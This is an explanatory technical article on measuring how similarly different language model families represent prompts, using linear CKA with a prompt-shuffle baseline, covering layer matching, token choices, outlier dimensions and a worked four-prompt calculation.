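# Comparing hidden states across language model families with linear CKA and a prompt-shuffle null

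## The question and the idea of comparing models through their prompts

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers use it to compare language models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes between reading a text and predicting the next word. As a check, they repeatedly shuffle one model's prompts and recompute the score each time. This prompt-shuffle null shows what scores to expect when the pairing of prompts carries no information. Most papers call it a permutation null, and some call it a shuffled-pair control or a correspondence permutation. Together, the score and the null help show whether two models, perhaps from different developers, represent text in a similar way internally.

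### Hidden states, layers and model families

A language model predicts how a given text, called the prompt, continues. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, transforms the result and outputs an updated list of the same length. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Its length, often a few thousand, is the model's width, and the number of layers is the model's depth.

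A model family is one developer's line of models, which share a design and usually a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia are examples. Two sizes of Llama are built alike, so a resemblance between their hidden states is unsurprising. A resemblance between a Llama and a Qwen model is more interesting, though it may also have an ordinary explanation, since developers probably train on much of the same public text.

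To compare two models, one runs the same n prompts through both and keeps a single hidden state per prompt from a chosen layer of each. Model A's hidden states form the rows of an n × d_A activation matrix X, where d_A is the model's width. Model B's hidden states likewise form an n × d_B matrix Y. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same prompt, but the columns have no such correspondence, which makes the matrices difficult to compare.

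### Why the numbers do not line up

If one model has a width of 2,048 and the other 4,096, half the columns of the wider model have no counterpart in the narrower one. Equal widths would not help much, because column 12 of one model need not correspond to column 12 of another. The axes of a model's hidden states are arbitrary up to rotation, and a few lines of algebra show why.

Suppose a block computes W_out σ(W_in x), where x is a hidden state, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear operation. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, so that QᵀQ is the identity. If we replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ, and W_out by Q W_out, the input to the nonlinearity is W_in QᵀQx, which is still W_in x. The block's output is the old output in rotated coordinates, and the next block's weights can be adjusted in the same way to receive it.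 *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this argument for a single block, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a suitably rotated language model gives the same output as the original for every input. The hidden states of the two models, however, might have almost no values in common.

The one exception is LayerNorm, a normalising step in some models. It subtracts from each hidden state the mean of its entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. A rotation changes what the model computes only if it moves this direction, so even these models have very many equivalent sets of axes. Training does not have to settle on one set either. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that when the random starting weights favour no direction,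 a network with rotated activations has the same distribution of training trajectories as an unrotated one.

A linear map fitted from A's columns to B's can usually match B's exactly, whether or not the models are related, if A's hidden state has at least as many dimensions as there are prompts. With thousands of dimensions, this condition is easy to meet.

### Comparing two tables of similarities

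The way round the problem is to leave the columns alone and compare relations between prompts. Consider three prompts:

- How long should I boil an egg?
- What can replace butter in a cake?
- How long can a landlord keep a deposit?

Suppose that in model A the two cooking prompts have similar hidden states and the legal prompt's is far from both. Model B is twice as wide and has entirely different axes, but its hidden states for the egg and butter prompts are also close together and far from the one for the landlord prompt. If we make a table for each model of the similarity between every pair of prompts, the two tables show the same pattern, even though no number in A's hidden states corresponds to any number in B's. Now suppose the hidden states in model C mostly reflect wording. The egg and landlord prompts would be close together because both begin with "How long", and the butter prompt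 would be far from both, so C's table would differ from the other two whatever C's width.

With real models, the usual measure of similarity between two hidden states is their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A model's Gram matrix is the n-by-n table of inner products between the hidden states for every pair of prompts. Before computing it, we subtract from each column of the activation matrix that column's average over the prompts, because otherwise whatever all the hidden states have in common would make every pair look alike. K denotes the centred Gram matrix of model A, and L that of model B.

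Both tables, K and L, are n × n, so they can be compared even if the models' hidden states differ in width. The arbitrary choice of axes doesn't matter either, because rotating the hidden states in X by Q leaves the Gram matrix unchanged: (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. K keeps the model's relational geometry, the pattern of similarities among the prompts. Linear CKA is the cosine between K and L, which measures how close the two tables are to being proportional.

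This indirect comparison loses little information about the centred hidden states on the chosen prompts. If K and L agree exactly, some rotation turns one model's centred states into the other's, once the narrower model's states are padded with zeros, so only the choice of axes is lost. A more serious limitation is that K covers only the prompts that went in. Three prompts give three pairs and a thousand give 499,500, but all 499,500 pairs still concern only those thousand prompts at one layer.

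### Where the measure comes from

Several fields arrived at this idea largely independently. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the subject, traces one line of work to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In 1970 they described a "second-order isomorphism", a match between two sets of relations among the same objects, rather than between the objects and their representations. The survey uses "representational alignment" to mean the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree, not whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended.

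In the same year, the statistician Yves Escoufier published the RV coefficient, which extends correlation from two variables to two whole tables. When each table has a single column, the coefficient reduces to the squared correlation (*Multivariate data analysis*, 2008). Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, illustrate its use with 43 brain tumours, each with 356 measurements of gene expression and 76 of changes in the genome. The coefficient measures how far tumours that are similar in the first table are also similar in the second. The tumours correspond to the prompts here, and the two sets of measurements correspond to two models with different widths.

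Neuroscientists faced the problem of the missing axes in its hardest form, because no one can say which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit of a computer model. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, proposed comparing tables of the dissimilarities between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as a signature of a representation's geometry. Its rows and columns both list the stimuli, each entry gives the distance between two stimuli's activity patterns, and the diagonal entries are zero. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the rank order of the entries across tables, which requires less agreement than linear CKA does.

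In machine learning, Nello Cristianini and colleagues defined an "alignment" between two kernels, functions that give the similarity of any two examples, in the early 2000s. Corinna Cortes and colleagues later studied the centred form, now called centred kernel alignment (CKA), and Kornblith and colleagues used it in 2019 to compare the hidden layers of neural networks. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights should have corresponding layers, so they tested whether CKA could find them. CKA succeeded, but the earlier measures they tried, which were based on canonical correlation, failed.

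Kornblith and colleagues also state that CKA with a plain inner product is the RV coefficient. This matters because statisticians already knew of a problem with the RV coefficient that users of CKA would have to rediscover. Years before CKA was applied to neural networks, a review by Josse and Holmes warned that a high value need not mean any relationship, and described the remedy of permuting the rows of one table. Josse and Holmes had also complained that the literature on kernel measures of dependence seemed to overlook the RV coefficient.

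### Why a shared geometry would matter

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to scores of this kind. It proposes that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even modalities (images or text, say) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are more likely to find the good ones, and that training favours simple solutions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones resembled each other more. They also compared language models with vision models on captions and images from Wikipedia, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled the vision models. Their main measure was neighbour overlap, the share of each input's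 nearest inputs that two models have in common. They had tried CKA first, but it showed only a very weak trend.

A more practical reason to compare models is that it might help us reuse probes and monitors. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a prompt asks for legal advice. A monitor runs a probe while the model is in use and raises a flag when the property appears. Each works only on the hidden states of the model it was built for, so developers have to rebuild it for every new model. If two models had the same relational geometry, a fitted map between their hidden states could perhaps allow a probe built for one to work on the other.

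Work on image classifiers offers some encouragement for this. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) passed the activations of one network through a fitted affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) into the later layers of another network with the same design, and in many cases the combination lost little accuracy. But combinations that worked well could differ in their CKA values, and a similarity value did not necessarily indicate how well the joined network performed. Reuse therefore needs to be tested directly, even when the score is high.

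### What would unrelated models score?

These comparisons are useful only if we can tell a high score from a low one. In the three-prompt example, if every model has one prompt that is the odd one out, and it is random in each, two models with nothing in common will still agree on it one time in three. Using more prompts makes such a coincidence rarer, but does not by itself bring the expected CKA of two unrelated models to zero. In simulations by Smilde and colleagues, described by Josse and Holmes, the RV coefficient was 0.85 for two uncorrelated tables, which a reader would naturally take for a close match, and it rose to 0.99 as the correlation between the tables grew.

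A low score is just as easy to misread. When Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models, neighbour overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that was strong or poor agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated models would on average share k/(n−1) of each input's k nearest neighbours. That is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the setting in which Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison. The 0.16 is far from identity, but it is about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers, which makes it a more impressive result than the 0.85.

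Gröger and colleagues conclude that a similarity score cannot be interpreted without a baseline, which they obtain by shuffling. After they correct for this baseline, CKA largely stops rising with model size, but neighbour overlap still rises. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the way the correction handles a maximum over many layers can remove the rise in CKA, and that convergence of the whole geometry remains an open question. The dispute is about how to set the baseline, which a raw CKA value lacks.

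## Collecting the two activation matrices: prompts, token positions and matched layers

Row i of matrix X and row i of matrix Y correspond to the same prompt. Building the matrices requires a choice at almost every step, and some of these choices can greatly change the CKA score.

### From a prompt list to paired rows

Each prompt goes through the model on its own, so that its row in the activation matrix depends only on that prompt. If two prompts shared one context, the hidden states of the second would also depend on the first. Prompts can be batched, but the software usually adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the row has to come from a real token.

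The prompts must also be in the same order for both models. If one pipeline sorts its prompts by length to save time and the other doesn't, this accidental shuffle will make two similar models look unrelated. A 512-token limit cuts long texts at different places for different tokenizers, so the two models would receive different passages. Cutting the text by characters before tokenization avoids this.

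### One vector per prompt

A prompt of 20 tokens has 20 hidden states at every layer, but we need one per prompt. A common choice is the last token's hidden state. In models such as Llama and Qwen, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The main alternative is the mean over all the prompt's tokens, which depends less on how the prompt ends but includes early tokens whose states reflect very little of the text.

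The last token's hidden state may reflect how a text ends more than what it is about. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, took a web text about ice climbing and used last-token states to find its ten nearest neighbours in a sample of 2,048 texts. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of the ten neighbours in common. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma had six of ten in common. None of Llama's neighbours at layer 30 were among its neighbours at layer 10, and Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature that linked the layer-30 neighbours.

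The first token can distort a mean taken over all the tokens in a prompt. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports abnormally large values at start tokens and at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as a full stop. Suppose the first token has the value 8,000 in one coordinate whatever the prompt. This adds 400 to the mean of a 20-token prompt but only 200 to the mean of a 40-token prompt, so the coordinate mostly reflects prompt length. Leaving the first token out of the mean helps, but subtracting the column average doesn't, because the contribution differs between prompts. Full stops matter for last-token states too. If only half the prompts end in one, that difference alone could dominate the comparison, so it is safer to end all prompts in the same way.

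We could also skip the choice and keep every token as its own row, which gives many more rows from the same prompts. This works when the tokens line up between the two matrices. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks token positions this way to compare parts of a single model, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does so to compare models trained from different random seeds.

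Using one row per token usually fails across model families because their tokenizers can split the same text differently. One tokenizer might keep "landlord" whole while another splits it into "land" and "lord". From that point on, row i of X and row i of Y come from different pieces of text. The matrices also end up with different numbers of rows, so we can't compute CKA. Trimming the longer matrix makes the row counts equal but leaves the rows mismatched. Another option is to keep only the positions where both tokenizers finish a word, but each prompt would then contribute several rows that are not independent, which complicates the prompt shuffle.

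### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks the beginning and end of each turn. If we apply the template, the last token is typically the same marker for every prompt. This removes the problem of different endings, but each family has its own markers, so the two models read slightly different input. If we leave the template out, both models read identical text, but the chat model reads it in a format that was rare in its later training.

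Plain text is the obvious choice for two base models, which have had no chat training. I doubt there is a single right answer for chat models, so the safest course is to compute the score both with plain text and with each model's chat template.

The kind of prompt also affects the measured similarity. Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two were similar at corresponding layers throughout. On prompts from a test of instruction following, their later layers were much less similar. A researcher who used only web text would have missed most of what instruction tuning changed.

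### Which prompts, and how many

If the prompts are all recipes, the comparison only measures how the two models arrange recipes, so general web text is a more natural default for a general question. However, a prompt list that mixes very different topics or lengths can produce a high CKA score by itself.

Wolfram and Schein also tried 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. Models still agreed on many nearest neighbours, but the pattern across layers was different. Early and late layers resembled each other across models, whatever their exact depth, while middle layers did not. The early and late layers tended to group strings by their last few characters, so that strings ending in "Uc" became neighbours. This agreement is real and would pass a shuffle test, but it has little to do with how the models represent language.

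In another test, they gave one model passages from English books and the other model German translations of the same passages. The agreement was weaker than with a single language but still present, and it was strongest in the middle layers. Shared wording can't explain the remaining agreement, so translated prompts are a useful addition when two models are suspected of agreeing only on surface features.

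Recent studies have mostly used one or two thousand prompts. More prompts make the estimate steadier and lower the CKA score that unrelated models would get. They can also change what a measure responds to. When Shi and colleagues computed neighbour overlap between vision models and language models, using ten neighbours, the median fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The models were the same, but the ten nearest neighbours are closer when there are more images, so two models must match in finer detail to agree on them. Scores from prompt sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Duplicates are also worth removing, because in another experiment by Shi and colleagues, two of the 1,024 captions were identical, which left ties that different programs broke differently.

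### Matching layers by relative depth

Two models rarely have the same number of layers, so "layer 16" does not identify the same stage in both. The usual rule is to match layers by relative depth, the fraction of the way through the model. Layer 16 of 32 is halfway, so its match in a 28-layer model is layer 14. Layer ℓ of a model with L_A layers goes with layer ℓ × L_B / L_A of a model with L_B layers, rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, layer 10 of 32 goes with layer 9 of 28, since 10 × 28 / 32 is 8.75.

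The match between layers can shift because some software counts the token vectors that enter the first layer as layer 0 and some doesn't. It can also shift if we read activations from different places inside a layer, so the place should be the same in both models. Most comparisons use the output of the whole block, but *Unraveling Syntax* reads the outputs of the attention part (which mixes information between tokens) and the feed-forward part separately, and *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* uses 11 places in every layer.

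### A test of the rule on 24 models

Matching by relative depth assumes that models go through similar stages at a similar pace. Wolfram and Schein tested this with 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. For every pair of models, they compared each layer of one with each layer of the other, producing a grid of scores. They used the last token of 2,048 web texts and measured the overlap between ten nearest neighbours. If the assumption holds, the high scores should run along the grid's diagonal, from the models' first layers to their last.

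For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths had similar neighbours, while layers at different depths of the same model tended to have different ones. Agreement across models was about as high in the middle layers as in the early and late layers.

To check that this was not chance, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. Adjacent layers of a model are similar, so the cells of the grid are not independent, as an ordinary t-test requires them to be. They therefore cut each grid into blocks of 5 × 5 cells and assembled randomly drawn blocks into 100,000 new grids per pair, which preserved the similarity between adjacent cells but destroyed any diagonal. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10. This procedure scrambles layers rather than prompts, so it tests whether two models agree most near the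 diagonal, whereas the prompt-shuffle null tests whether they agree at all.

The result supports the general idea better than the exact rule. When two models differ in depth, the "diagonal" in this test is a wide band. For Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, the definition puts 49 of Llama's layers in the band for each layer of Mistral, which is 61% of all the cells. The most similar layers did stay fairly close to proportional depth in all pairs, but there were visible departures:

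- Between the 80-layer and the 32-layer model, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, and the larger model's middle layers were squeezed into far fewer layers of the smaller one. Relative depth would match layer 15 of the larger model with layer 6 of the smaller, when its best match is probably nearer layer 15.
- In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of 32 agreed well with layer 20 of 42. The rule would have chosen layer 13.

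Wolfram and Schein used neighbour overlap rather than linear CKA, and they mention earlier comparisons of language models whose similarity measures showed no diagonal. Their 24 models also include no Qwen or Pythia models. Their study makes relative depth a reasonable default for linear CKA, particularly for models of similar depth, but does not show that layers at the same relative depth match under that measure.

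### A fixed match or a full grid

With a 32-layer and a 28-layer model, we can compute one score for a pair of layers chosen in advance, 28 scores along the diagonal, or all 896 scores in the grid of layer pairs.

Fixing which layers to compare gives a clean test, with one score and one null. But the score can be misleadingly low if the two models reach the same stage of processing at different depths. The full grid of layer pairs would reveal this, and the pattern of scores in it is often more informative than how high they are. With the random strings, for example, a high score between two late layers might have looked like evidence that the models process text in a similar way, but the grid lacked the diagonal of high scores that a shared process would produce.

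Reporting only the highest cell in the grid is misleading, because the best of 896 scores will look good even for unrelated models. It seems best to choose which layers to match before computing any scores, use the score for that match in the test, and include the full grid as description.

### Outlier dimensions

Even with the right rows and layers, a few columns can largely determine the CKA score. In many language models, a handful of the hidden state's coordinates, called outlier dimensions, take values far larger than the rest.

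A hidden state might have 2,048 coordinates, of which 2,047 are about +1 or −1 after centring, in no particular pattern, and one is about +100 or −100. In the inner product of two prompts' states, the ordinary coordinates mostly cancel and together contribute about 45 in either direction, while the outlier contributes about 10,000 or −10,000. The Gram matrix then depends on little except whether two prompts have the same sign in that one coordinate.

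An outlier can dominate CKA only if it varies between prompts, since centring removes a constant of any size. If the outliers of both models vary with the same thing, such as whether the prompt ends in a full stop, CKA will be high even if the models differ in everything else. If only one model has such an outlier, CKA will probably be low even if the rest of their activations match.

The second case is likely to come up in comparisons across families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B grow gradually and reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without such values needed hundreds of directions.

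*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are huge values at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at most tokens. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of these coordinates had the massive activations. We may therefore be able to avoid massive activations by choosing a different token, but outlier features will be present at most tokens we could choose.

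Researchers knew of the problem before they applied CKA widely to language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) studied how a few dimensions distort cosine similarity between hidden states. There are several remedies, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares some of them in a different setting, the training of sparse autoencoders (networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features). Three of them would carry over to CKA, with some care:

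- Scaling every centred state to the same length stops a few very long states from dominating, but does little about a coordinate that is large in all of them.
- Dropping the states that are more than ten times as long as the median removes the worst cases. For CKA, we would have to drop the same prompts from both matrices.
- Whitening rescales the data so that all directions vary about equally. This tames the outliers, but it also gives directions that are mostly noise as much weight as the important ones.

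One can also object to removing outliers at all, since the model uses them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models and found that they generally help the model predict frequent words. A score without them compares only the rest of the hidden state, which is often what we want to know about, but it is not the "true" score.

### Zeroing the top 1% of dimensions

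In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the outliers make. They were studying distillation, in which a small student model learns from teacher models, and used linear CKA to see which student and teacher layers were already similar. The student had 1.5 billion parameters. Three teachers were the same size and came from the same line of models. The other three, which Fang and colleagues call cross-family, had 7 billion parameters and separate later training. All seven models have 28 blocks, so matching by depth meant pairing blocks with the same number.

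The student wrote responses to 192 prompts on mathematics, code and logic, and every model then read the same responses. Because the models share a tokenizer, Fang and colleagues could use tokens as rows, taking up to 128 from each response and 24,568 in total. To test how much the scores depended on the prompts, they resampled the prompts with replacement 200 times, keeping each prompt's rows together, and recomputed CKA each time. This grouping is right because tokens from one response are far from independent. The resulting spread shows how the score might vary with other prompts, but estimating what unrelated models would score requires a shuffle.

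With the same-family teachers, CKA averaged about 0.99 over the first 25 blocks and dropped only near the output. With the cross-family teachers, it fell to a deep trough at block 13, was high again from blocks 21 to 27, and dropped to between 0.54 and 0.64 at the last block.

Fang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the largest 1% of dimensions set to zero. Before centring, they ranked the dimensions in each model and block by average absolute value and zeroed the top 15 of 1,536 in the smaller models and the top 36 of 3,584 in the larger ones.

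| Comparison with the student | All dimensions | Top 1% set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Same-family teachers, last block | 0.886–0.930 | 0.948–0.976 |
| Cross-family teachers, block 13 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.430–0.451 |

So 1% of the dimensions accounted for much of the apparent disagreement at block 13, but not all of it, since the trough remained there. In the same-family comparison, the drop at the last block nearly disappeared and the lowest points moved to blocks 18, 19 and 22. Someone looking for the layer where related models differ most would therefore have picked a different one from the second set of curves than from the first.

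Zeroing raised the scores here, but removing an outlier that two models share would lower their score. Ranking dimensions by average absolute value is also a rough method, because the top 1% can include dimensions that are large but constant, which centring would have removed anyway. Ranking by variance would better identify the dimensions that affect the score.

All seven models are built on Qwen, so comparisons between them are not cross-family in the sense used here. The trough is therefore not evidence of how Llama compares with Qwen, but it does show that two sizes of one family can score as low as 0.12 at matched layers when the outliers are included.

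### Preprocessing can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues found that preprocessing can change the direction of a result as well as its size. They compared 17 vision models with BLOOMZ, a family of language models from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, on 1,024 images and their captions. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between the language model's size and CKA minus its shuffle baseline, then averaged the correlations over the vision models. The correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step in size and −1 if it falls at every step. Because these were vision-language pairs, the exact figures may not carry over to two language models.

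At mid depth, clipping extreme values and then scaling every state to unit length, as Huh and colleagues had done, gave a trend of 0.70. Scaling alone gave −1.00. With the same models, captions and layers, clipping therefore determined whether larger language models appeared more or less like vision models. The trend in neighbour overlap also reversed, from 0.84 with clipping to −0.92 without it.

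A likely reason is that scaling alone lets an outlier dominate the state. A state with 100 in one coordinate and ±1 in the other 2,047 has a length of about 110, so scaling it to unit length makes the outlier 0.91 and every other coordinate about 0.009. If we first clip all values at 5, the outlier becomes 0.11 and the others 0.022, and the others together outweigh it. If the outliers in BLOOMZ also change with model size, they could account for most of a trend in the scaled but unclipped data. Shi and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

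However, the researchers had named unit-length scaling as their secondary preprocessing before they ran the experiment. This practice is worth copying, because when two reasonable options give opposite answers, a researcher who chooses between them afterwards could report either one.

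## How linear CKA is computed and what it ignores

Linear CKA takes two activation matrices, X and Y, and returns a single number. The calculation has three steps:

1. From every column of X, subtract the column's mean over the n prompts. Do the same for Y.
2. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get the centred Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the n² products, and divide the sum by ‖K‖ times ‖L‖.

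Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm of K, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we write ⟨K, L⟩ for the sum in step 3, the formula is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

This is the ordinary cosine between two lists of numbers, with each table read off as one list of n² entries.

If only an uncentred Gram matrix is available, subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix, gives the same K as step 1. Every row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, which is a quick way to check the code.

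It is best to convert hidden states to 32 or 64 bits before computing CKA. Many models output them as 16-bit numbers, and float16, a common 16-bit format, can't hold values above 65,504. Squaring an outlier of 8,000 gives 64 million, which overflows.

### Four prompts worked in full

Suppose we run four prompts through model A, which has a width of 2, and model B, which has a width of 3:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
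|---|---|---|
| 1. How long should I boil an egg? | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2. What can replace butter in a cake? | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 3. How long can a landlord keep a deposit? | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0, 1) |
| 4. What can a tenant do about damp? | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0, −1) |

In both models, the first coordinate separates cooking prompts from legal ones. A's second coordinate separates "How long" prompts from "What can" prompts in both topics. B has one coordinate that separates the two cooking prompts and another that separates the two legal ones, so no coordinate in B groups the egg prompt with the landlord prompt.

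Every column already has a mean of zero, so step 1 changes nothing. In step 2, the entry of K for prompts 1 and 2 is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and the other entries are computed the same way.

| K (model A) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| **2** | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| **3** | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| **4** | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

| L (model B) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
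| **1** | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| **2** | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| **3** | −4 | −4 | 5 | 3 |
| **4** | −4 | −4 | 3 | 5 |

The tables differ only in the entries that compare prompts on different topics. In A, the egg prompt is slightly closer to the landlord prompt (−3) than to the tenant prompt (−5) because of the shared wording. In B, it is equally far from both (−4).

For step 3, the first row contributes 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 + (−3)(−4) + (−5)(−4) = 66. The other three rows contribute 66 each as well, so ⟨K, L⟩ is 264. The squared entries add up to 272 in K and 264 in L. The score is therefore

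CKA = 264 / √(272 × 264) = 0.985.

That looks like a near-perfect match, although a third of all possible shuffles of the four prompts give exactly the same score.

### The same number from the columns

We can also compute linear CKA without forming either Gram matrix:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

This is the feature form, and X and Y must be centred here too. To see why it agrees with the first formula, we need the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Because L is symmetric, adding up the products of matching entries of K and L gives the trace of KL. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

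⟨K, L⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖².

The last step holds because tr(MᵀM) is the sum of the squared entries of M, for any matrix M. Replacing Y with X gives ‖K‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, and replacing X with Y gives ‖L‖ = ‖YᵀY‖. Neha Verma's *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail* gives the derivation line by line.

In the example, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 16, 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and both have zeros elsewhere. XᵀY has the rows (16, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). The squared entries of the three matrices sum to 272, 264 and 264, as before.

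Each entry of XᵀY is n − 1 times the covariance between one column of A and one column of B. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries, so CKA can't be negative. It is zero only if every column of A is uncorrelated with every column of B, and it reaches 1 only if K and L are proportional. The numerator divided by (n − 1)² is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Many papers define CKA in terms of HSIC, which gives the same value because the factors of (n − 1)² cancel.

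Linear CKA ignores relationships that leave no linear correlation. If A is a single column with the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and B is a column of their squares, 4, 1, 1 and 4, then CKA is 0, even though A determines every value in B. Replacing the inner product with another kernel, such as the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, can let CKA detect such relationships. Kornblith and colleagues tried the RBF kernel and got results similar to the linear kernel's in most experiments, so they used the linear one by default.

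### Which form is cheaper

Forming K and L takes about n²(d_A + d_B) multiplications. The three products in the feature form take about n(d_A² + d_B² + d_A d_B). Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) includes both versions and recommends the feature form when there are more examples than features. Both versions give 0.55761 on the same random data.

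With 2,000 prompts and widths of 2,048 and 4,096, the Gram form needs about 25 billion multiplications and the feature form about 59 billion. When each token has its own row, the feature form needs fewer. Fang and colleagues had 24,568 rows and widths of 1,536 and 3,584, so the Gram form would need six times as many multiplications as the feature form. K alone would have 604 million entries and take up almost 5 gigabytes at 64 bits per entry.

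The Gram form also lets us reuse work when we compute many scores. To compare every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of a 28-layer model, we form 60 Gram matrices once and then take 896 inner products between them, whereas the feature form needs a new XᵀY for each of the 896 pairs. We can reuse the Gram matrices for the prompt shuffle too, since changing the order of the prompts only reorders their rows and columns.

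### Two misprinted formulas

Both forms are sometimes written incorrectly. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) square both norms in the denominator of the feature form. In the four-prompt example, this would give 264 / (272 × 264), or 0.004. The result would also depend on scale, so doubling all of A's activations would divide it by four.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in models that process speech and other sounds, prints the numerator of the Gram form as the Frobenius norm of the entry-by-entry product of K and L, where it should be the sum of that product's entries. The norm squares each entry before adding, so it loses the signs, and a pair of prompts that is similar in one model and dissimilar in the other counts as agreement. In the example, this formula gives 0.26.

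Anyone who copies a misprinted formula will get wrong scores, though neither misprint shows that the code behind the paper was wrong. A simple test is to compare a model with itself, which must give 1. Comparing A with itself gives 0.004 with the first misprint and 0.28 with the second. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) states the feature form correctly and uses it on the last-token states of 14 language models.

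### What leaves the score unchanged

Three kinds of change to a model's hidden states have no effect on linear CKA:

- **Rotating or reflecting them.** This leaves K as it was, as we saw earlier. Reordering the columns or flipping the sign of one is a special case.
- **Rescaling them all by the same factor.** If we multiply X by α, every entry of K grows by α². So do ⟨K, L⟩ and ‖K‖, and the ratio stays the same.
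- **Shifting all prompts equally.** If we add the same vector to every row of X, the column means absorb it, and step 1 removes it.

These changes all keep the distances between prompts in proportion. Williams (2025) shows in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* that linear CKA is equivalent to a comparison of squared distances. The squared distance between prompts i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. Centring the rows and columns of the table of squared distances removes the first two terms, because each is constant along a row or a column, and leaves −2K. The cosine between two centred tables is therefore CKA, which makes the measure closely related to the dissimilarity tables that neuroscientists use.

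All three changes apply to every prompt in the same way. Multiplying each prompt's state by its own factor, as happens when we scale every state to unit length, changes K and the score.

### Stretching a single direction

Rescaling only one direction can change the score a great deal. Suppose we multiply A's second column by 4, so that the egg prompt's state becomes (2, 4). This loses no information, since dividing by 4 restores the original, but A's largest differences are now between "How long" and "What can" rather than between cooking and law. ‖XᵀY‖² becomes 384, ‖XᵀX‖² becomes 4,352, and CKA falls from 0.985 to 0.358.

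Stretching the same column in both models can also raise the score. If we multiply the first column of each model's matrix by 10, CKA rises above 0.99999, even though the models' representations of wording differ exactly as they did before. A shared outlier dimension has the same effect.

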